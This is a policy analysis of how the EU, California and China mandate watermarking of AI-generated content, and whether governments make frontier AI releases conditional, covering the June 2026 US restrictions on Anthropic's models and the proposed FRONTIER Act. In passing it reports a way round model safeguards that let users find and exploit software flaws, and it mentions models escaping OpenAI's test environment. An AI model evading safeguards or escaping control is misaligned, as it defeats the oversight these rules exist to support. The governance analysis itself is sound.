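Text is harder to mark because a paragraph loses its metadata when someone pastes it elsewhere, so the mark has to be in the words.

A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next word. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed in 2023 that a secret rule should split the vocabulary in two and nudge the model towards the favoured half. Readers see ordinary prose, but anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured words. (In their method the split changes with the preceding word, which makes the rule harder to guess. The example here uses one fixed split.)

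If a person who doesn't know the rule writes 200 words, about 100 of them will be favoured ones by chance. The standard deviation, or how much the count typically differs from 100, is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A text with 140 favoured words is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts.

Short texts give much weaker evidence. Fourteen favoured words out of 20 is the same proportion, but chance produces at least that many about 6 per cent of the time. Editing also weakens the evidence. If an editor replaces half of the 200 words, the expected count falls from 140 to 120. A detector that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag about one human essay in 350, or nearly 3,000 in a million. Computer code and lists of facts are also difficult to mark, because the model has few words to choose from.

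Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it had tested a related method on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no loss of quality, so marking text probably has little effect on readers. However, whoever holds the secret rule decides who can check a text for the mark.

### Twenty detectors or one

If each developer runs a detector only for its own content, a newspaper may have to submit the railway picture to 20 tools. Using more tools also produces more false alarms. If each of the 20 wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine photographs, independently of the others, about 18 per cent of genuine photographs would be wrongly flagged by at least one tool.

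With a common detector, the newspaper could check once, against a single threshold. Each developer could keep its own watermark and add a short code, in a common format, that identifies the developer. The shared service could then forward the picture to that developer's tool.

The shared service would also create new risks. A forger with unlimited access could keep altering a picture until it passed. If every developer used the same secret key, one leak would compromise all of their marks. The operator could see which pictures people were checking, including a journalist's unpublished ones. Allowing only newsrooms and large platforms to use the service would hinder forgers, but it would leave everyone else dependent on those organisations.

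Near-universal membership also makes a missing mark informative. Imagine 1,000 pictures, half of them made by AI. If developers mark 40 per cent of the AI pictures, 800 pictures have no mark, and 300 of those, or 37.5 per cent, come from AI. If developers mark 90 per cent, only 50 of the 550 unmarked pictures, or about 9 per cent, come from AI. Viewers can learn something from a mark as soon as the first developer adopts it, but they can infer little from its absence until nearly all developers have. The last few developers to join therefore matter almost as much as the last few gambling sites did for GAMSTOP.

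A developer also has a commercial reason to stay out, because some customers dislike marks. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review by the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how the Chinese company ByteDance puts visible watermarks on free users' output from its Dreamina service but lets premium subscribers avoid them. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, has no watermark by default. Customers may object less to marks they can't see, but marking still looks more like the public-good game than the coordination game.

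### How often the marks are there, and how often they survive

Adoption was low before the recent laws took effect. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University examined 50 widely used image generators and reported in 2025 that only 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking.

Content markings fared worse across platforms. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. In a larger test that year by the publication Indicator, platforms labelled only about 30 per cent of 516 posts of AI-generated content. The platforms had little legal reason to do better at the time.

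Chinese platforms did have a legal duty, but unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find. OCPL reports finding many on WeChat and Rednote in early June 2026, nine months after the rules took effect. The search was informal, so it gives no failure rate. Chinese regulators said one two-month campaign had removed 960,000 problematic items of all kinds, which is less than 1 per cent of the number of videos Chinese users upload in a day.

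When the mark is gone, platforms fall back on detectors that look for patterns typical of AI-generated content. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91 per cent on fully AI-generated images but only 55 per cent on real photographs that AI had partly altered. Accuracy can also drop by up to 40 percentage points on content from a model the detector wasn't trained on. Platforms have wrongly flagged so much human work as AI-generated that some Chinese artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove they made it.

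No available marking method is secure against a determined and skilled person. Watermarks generally survive light editing better than metadata does, but heavier changes weaken them. A mandate could therefore make most ordinary AI content identifiable, but it would be much less effective against a foreign intelligence service.

### What the EU and California require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. An amending law gave existing systems a few extra months to comply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, dates the law to July. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and since 2 December to older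 ones. This grandfathering period is much shorter than eCall's open-ended exemption for old car designs.

The Act sets a performance requirement and doesn't name a technology. Marks must be effective, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. A code of practice suggests how to comply, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The code discusses error rates and robustness but, as OCPL points out, sets no numerical thresholds. Two providers could probably both comply even if neither's detector reads the other's marks well.

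A provider that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. But nobody has to approve the marking before a system goes on sale.

California's SB 942, passed in 2024, originally covered only AI generators with more than a million monthly users. A second law, AB 853, delayed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other businesses. The state amended the rules again on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that this amendment, SB 1000, removed the user threshold, so the law now covers almost any generator that the public can use in California.

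The bill text in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026) requires hidden marks in images, video and audio but not in plain text. Each mark must identify the provider, the system, the time and the individual item, and must work with widely recognised industry standards. The provider must also offer a free tool that recognises its own content or send users to another organisation's tool, which would allow developers to share one. The bill limits what the provider may keep about people who use the tool, and lets the provider restrict access to the tool to prevent misuse.

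From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to detect provenance data in widely adopted formats and show it to users, according to CalMatters' *AB 2713* (2026). To reduce the loss of credentials at upload, platforms may not knowingly remove this data where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to offer marks for genuine recordings.

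The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers and large platforms. If courts count only one violation per day, a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million, a negligible amount for a large developer.

California does have one rule that controls access. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) contains a refusal duty for websites that offer AI models for download. From 1 January 2027, they may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required marks. The developer then loses a distribution channel even if it is abroad and ignores Californian fines. But the word "knowingly" weakens the duty, since the law doesn't require a website to test the models it hosts. The clause that makes each day a separate violation also leaves these websites out. (Open-weight models raise further problems, because users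 can change them after downloading.)

California has meanwhile softened a similar duty. A developer previously had to revoke a customer's licence if the customer modified the model so that it no longer complied. Under SB 1000, the developer may notify the customer instead, but must report the customer to the attorney general if the problem continues.

| Rule | In force | Main consequence of a breach | Access condition? |
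|---|---|---|---|
| EU: providers mark output | August 2026, or December 2026 for existing systems | Fine | No |
| California: providers mark output | August 2026, wider since September | Civil penalty | No |
| California: large platforms keep and show marks | January 2027 | Civil penalty | No |
| California: websites don't offer unmarked models | January 2027 | Civil penalty for the website; the model loses its host | Yes, through a refusal duty |
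| China: providers and platforms label content | September 2025 | Warnings, correction orders, sometimes removal | Partly |
| China: app stores check labelling | September 2025 | The store can withhold the listing | Yes |

The EU and California could still end up with a common system. California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) reports that the three chairs of the group that drafted the European marking rules called those rules aligned with California's. They said this before the September amendments, but those amendments moved California closer to common industry standards.

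### What Chinese app stores check

*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, English translation in AGORA) requires Chinese providers to put a hidden label in the metadata of every AI-generated file. The label includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the file. Platforms must check for this label and show users a visible notice when they find it. If the label is missing but the uploader admits using AI, or the platform detects signs of it, the platform tells users that the content may be AI-generated or is suspected to be.

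The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a compulsory national standard that took effect on the same day as the Measures, sets the technical format. Regulators also issued rules for the codes that identify providers, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. A platform can therefore read any compliant provider's label without a private agreement, which makes the scheme shared infrastructure in the full sense. But the compulsory hidden label is metadata, which converting or re-exporting a file can erase, and the Measures only encourage watermarks.

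Article 7 requires app stores, when they review an app, to ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, to examine the developer's labelling materials. The article doesn't say what a store must do if the materials are inadequate. Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled* (2025) described proper labelling as one of the criteria for approval, and at least one large store treats it that way.

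Huawei requires the documents before a developer can request an app's release in mainland China. If users can export AI-generated files, the developer submits a statement about how it labels them; otherwise, it submits screenshots of the visible labels. It must also show that it has registered its algorithm with the government and passed a security assessment. Huawei's list doesn't include a sample file, although its reviewers could generate one themselves. A developer could complete the statement in good faith and get its app listed even if its software sometimes omitted the metadata.

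Regulators have also used the stores to exclude apps that were already listed. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reported that in November 2025 regulators ordered the operators of a group of apps to correct their labelling, and removed apps from stores or shut them down. These apps had either passed the stores' check or been listed before it began.

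*China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in April 2026 regulators found labelling failures in three ByteDance products, including the popular video editor CapCut. The measures listed this time in Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) were inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. These failures may have been less serious than those in November, but a regulator would also find it harder to remove an app that many people depend on, and the same would be true of a frontier chatbot.

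Total enforcement figures are little help in judging the stores' check. MLex (2026) reported that China removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products between April and July, but the campaign covered many kinds of abuse. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) counted 13,421 penalised accounts in an earlier campaign, which targeted people posting content rather than the apps that made it. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that major companies, including DeepSeek and the owners of the largest social apps, introduced labels when the rules began. These companies also faced direct legal duties, so the labels can't be credited entirely to the stores.

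The check also misses AI services that people use through a web browser. Providers of some of these services must submit labelling materials when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. Overseas providers don't, and Chinese users can reach some of their services through virtual private networks and post the results in China.

A stricter check, in which app stores test the apps themselves, would take little effort. If an app randomly left 5 per cent of its files unlabelled, a store that generated 60 test files would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unlabelled file. The store could repeat the test after every update, whereas a written statement describes the app only as it was on the day the developer signed it.

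## Does any government already make frontier AI release conditional?

The Chinese government usually reviews an AI service before release, and app stores then check how the app labels its output. The European Commission can restrict a model already on the market, and in June 2026 the US government held back models from two companies for about two weeks each. But none of these governments makes release depend on joining a safety monitoring system with rival developers. Some require developers to report incidents to a common office, but a developer that fails to report usually faces a fine and can keep its model on sale.

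### China's review before launch

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering its public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers nearly any general-purpose chatbot. The company applies to the provincial office of the internet regulator and describes its training data, safeguards and own test results. Officials try out the model and pass the application to the national regulator.

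A 2024 guideline from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and in a random sample of 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. The guideline lists 31 risks, most of them about political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights, so a model that was very good at planning cyberattacks could probably still pass.

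In China, companies that use a model only internally, or offer it only abroad, don't have to register. The rules cover services, not published weights, so a developer can probably release an open-weight model without approval. Anyone who then builds a public chatbot on it in China has to register.

Registration is a condition of access, but each company passes or fails it alone. The labelling format is the main thing Chinese developers must have in common. China plans further AI legislation. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but adds no new approval requirement for frontier models.

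### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model.

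The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask the developer to fix problems. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which works much better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. A developer that ignores such a request faces the same maximum fine as for breaking the marking rules, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

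A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. By the time they release a model, signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on its risks. They also report incidents within fixed deadlines, such as two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach like the theft of model weights. Several leading American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

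All these developers report to the same office, but that office, like California's, has no duty to warn other developers about what it learns. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion covers models like the ones that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July.

### Two American interventions in June 2026

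President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets the government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). The order also told three agencies to work with companies on a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws (CGTN, 2026). The clearinghouse would be shared infrastructure, but joining it is also voluntary.

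Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was already on sale, so the order worked as a recall.

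According to press reports cited by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The method reportedly let users get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the directive. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging who was right.

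On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. He wrote in his letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Reddie (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

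OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the day of Lutnick's first letter. It said it was releasing them first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI described this arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more testing (Politis, *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*). Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

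| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Instrument | Export-control directive | Request |
| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| Access in the meantime | None at first, then Mythos 5 for selected partners | A small group of partners |
| End | 30 June | 9 July |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

The request delayed OpenAI's general release for almost as long as the directive kept Anthropic's models from most customers. OpenAI had just seen the government restrict a rival, which probably made the request harder to turn down. Neither case shows what the government would have done if a developer had refused.

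### Was the directive lawful?

The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a rule that lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

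Mayer Brown raises two main doubts. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the directive may also have targeted outputs that did not yet exist.

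Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world went much further than that worry. A company with employees in Canada that used Fable 5 sued to overturn the directive. Because the government withdrew the controls so soon, the courts may never settle the question.

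*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group for AI safety rules, calls the two interventions a "de facto" licensing scheme. That description is reasonable because the government decided who could use the models and when, but an ordinary licence comes with published requirements. Britain's gambling operators knew more than two months in advance that they had to connect to GAMSTOP, whereas Anthropic learned of its restriction on the day it took effect. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, but only under a process set out in statute. OpenAI said that limited previews for the government should not become the long-term default.

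Even the voluntary review was hard for outsiders to follow, because the administration was keeping the review's framework confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish it.

### State laws and a voluntary accord

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, but none appears to let officials block a model they consider unsafe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This approach produces evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

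New York's legislature originally went further, with a bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. All three states require developers to report incidents to officials, but not to rival developers.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord set no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December, a meeting also reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company now has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards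 for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing these dates. Amazon and Microsoft, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Each company can hire an auditor on its own, so the accord doesn't connect the six signatories to any common system.

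Two weeks before the signing, more than a dozen advocacy groups had told Senate leaders that voluntary agreements would not be enough. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its duties would increase with the developer's size.

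| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size | Publish a report at each release; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

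The bill's registration requirement comes closest to an access condition. Starting a year after the bill became law, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement contains little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete one. A developer that didn't file would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, so a developer that kept refusing to file might eventually have to stop. Cloud companies could go on serving that developer, because the bill doesn't require them to refuse.

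The bill's incident rules are broader than California's. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count, even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the July hack. But it doesn't define loss of control, and definitions can take years to settle. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the United States still hasn't settled what counts as a reportable "critical" incident four years after passing a law on reporting cyberattacks. Only officials who need the reports would see them, so rival developers would get at most the anonymised totals in a yearly report to Congress.

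The verifiers would be a kind of certified operator. A new official in the Commerce Department would license them, check that they were independent of the AI industry, and revoke the licence of any whose methods had become obsolete. At least every six months, a verifier would judge whether, given a developer's precautions, the expected benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. A verifier could serve several developers and pass on general lessons from its work, but the bill doesn't require this.

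A verifier could not stop a release. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report, but it doesn't list ignoring the verifier's recommendations as a violation. So a developer with a bad report could apparently keep selling its model, unless regulations added a duty to act on the report or the risk became imminent. ARI has complained that no law or proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate, and that complaint largely applies to this bill too.

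### A 45-day emergency stop

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

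Courts could not review the provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for more than twice as long as it did in the Anthropic case before a judge considered whether it had good reason. However, the Secretary would have to explain the basis for the order, say what would end it, and send Congress a copy within three days. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not get around it by distillation.

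Nobody in the government, including the President, could use any other way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out a repeat of the June directive on those grounds, but an administration might still cite a different reason, as this one did with foreign military intelligence.

Officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not adjust it as training becomes more efficient.

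### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The July bill overrides state law on fewer subjects (transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks) but sets no end date.

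The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause would also bar states from making developers obtain a certificate, registration or other approval of their precautions against catastrophic risk before releasing a model. The override of state laws has no separate starting date, so it would presumably apply immediately, a year before most of the developers' federal duties begin. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's proposed federal law, which would also replace state laws.

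Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verifiers, also welcomed it. A single national rule would help a shared system, because developers would lose some of the benefit of sharing if they used three incompatible incident formats. But if developers shared nothing under the national rule, states would lose their freedom to experiment without that benefit being gained.

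### Who tests, and who can refuse

Senate negotiators considered a stronger power to block models than the one in the House bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that developers would have had a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could have challenged a blocked release in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might have been able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

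The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A separate proposal for 45 days of government access before release also failed to advance in September. Cantwell later announced her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

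The developers disagree about blocking too. OpenAI's June plan would require models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. Khan's main criticism is that the strength of such a rule depends on the evaluator's capacity to keep up.

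Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes a team 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI evaluates two of them and the other three go on sale untested. If developers had to wait for the result instead, all five models would be tested, but the last would come out after 90 days. Because a staff shortage would then delay releases, developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger budget for CAISI, although they would also have a reason to lobby for easier tests.

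Evaluation can be useful even without the power to block a release, because a bad result could alarm customers, support a lawsuit or persuade the government to use some other power. Khan notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run evaluator might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. ARI reaches a similar conclusion and wants the government to do the evaluations until a private market exists.

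Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed tests, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, would allow this only if the government first convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Few other governments have much in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30 per cent) had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment, and the same was true of reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

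| Regime or proposal | Can the government stop a release? | Must the developer join anything shared with its rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| China: registration | Yes, before a public launch | Only the common labelling format |
| EU: AI Act | Mainly after release, by a request backed by fines | Partly; all report incidents to one office, which need not warn rivals |
| US: June 2026 directive | It did so for 18 days, on disputed legal grounds | No |
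| US: June 2026 executive order | No, the review is voluntary | No, the clearinghouse is voluntary |
| California, New York and Illinois | Apparently not on safety grounds | Partly; developers report incidents to the state |
| White House accord | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Partly; developers register and report incidents to one office |
| Senate negotiators' plan (stalled) | Yes, subject to challenge in court | None reported |
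| OpenAI's plan | No, CAISI could only evaluate | No common system between developers |
| Anthropic's June plan | Yes, if a model fails its tests | No common system reported |

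## Do the features that made earlier mandates work exist in frontier AI?

Five features helped earlier mandates work, and frontier AI has most of them only in part. The US government has already stopped a hosted model within hours, and a government could connect hosted developers to a common reporting channel fairly soon. But scientists have not agreed on a test of whether a model is safe enough to release, and developers release new models much faster than governments write rules. People can usually download a model about as capable within months of a hosted release. A condition on release would therefore cover a lot of ordinary use, but a determined attacker could get around it.

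| Feature | Where it helped before | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A point of access the regulator controls | Airspace closed to aircraft without ADS-B Out | Yes for hosted models; weak for downloaded and internal ones |
| An agreed and testable standard | One eCall message format for all carmakers | Close for incident reports; no for dangerous capabilities |
| A cheap way for others to see who complies | The public database that phone carriers check | Not yet, though a public list would be easy to make |
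| A receiving system that works before the duty begins | Call centres that had to be ready before eCall cars | Partly; some offices take reports but need not warn rivals |
| Technology that changes slowly compared with the rule | ADS-B equipment, with almost ten years to install it | No for tests of models; closer for reporting formats |

### Who could turn a developer away?

Hosted services give regulators their strongest point of access. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 for every customer (Willison, 2026). Vercel, which passes other companies' requests to AI models, also suspended Fable 5 for its users, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The market is also concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 95 per cent of what businesses spend on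 AI through APIs. Menlo invests in Anthropic, but even if its estimate is somewhat too high, a regulator could reach most paid use through a handful of companies.

Cloud hosts could refuse models whose developers are out of the regulator's reach. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A duty on cloud hosts would cover models on rented servers. But a host may not know which model a customer has loaded, and a company with its own servers doesn't need a host.

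App stores matter less, though China's already check how apps label their output. People can open a chatbot in a browser, and businesses connect their software to models directly. According to Menlo Ventures, AI agents generate 80 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and app stores have no control over that traffic.

Chip suppliers could refuse to sell to a developer before it trained anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so few firms would have to enforce this condition. But the condition would do little about chips already sold, and Belfield accepts that the case for it weakens if developers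 learn to train with much less computing power or to spread training over many sites. Developers can also use chips in another country over the internet. The Trump administration has been working on a rule to limit China's ability to do this, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*.

Corporate customers might do some of the regulator's work. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, argues that few large corporations would use models from a developer without a recognised safety certificate. He also expects such a developer to struggle to find insurance. Recent purchasing decisions give some reason for doubt. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending by almost half after making two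 Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers. Coinbase had no such certificate to insist on, so this isn't a direct test of Ball's prediction. But a certificate would probably have to affect a buyer's legal liability or insurance to outweigh savings of that size.

### What could a regulator test?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. Most AI risk standards predate these models and cover narrower systems, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. During the June restrictions, Ball complained that nobody, including the officials granting permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it.

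Choosing a pass mark would be difficult because a model near the legal limit could easily pass one reasonable test and fail another. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, but on long attacks against simulated networks, it matched only models released almost seven months earlier. Those networks had no active defenders, and AISI thought its set-up slightly underestimated what open-weight models could do. Results also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

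Reporting standards are closer to ready. The OECD already has a common format, and an inspector could test a developer's connection by asking the developer to file a dummy report. Regulators still have to settle what counts as an incident, as California discovered in July. Standards for misuse detectors are further behind. Nobody seems to have agreed on how many harmful users a detector must catch, or how many innocent ones it may flag. A law could require every developer to run a detector, but without those limits a regulator would have trouble proving that a developer with a bad one had broken the law.

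### Who can see, and who is listening?

A phone carrier can look up another carrier before taking its calls, but someone buying an AI product often can't tell which model it uses. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only because an independent developer identified it, IANS reports. Spending records don't help much either, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which helped investigate all three companies, warned that users can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

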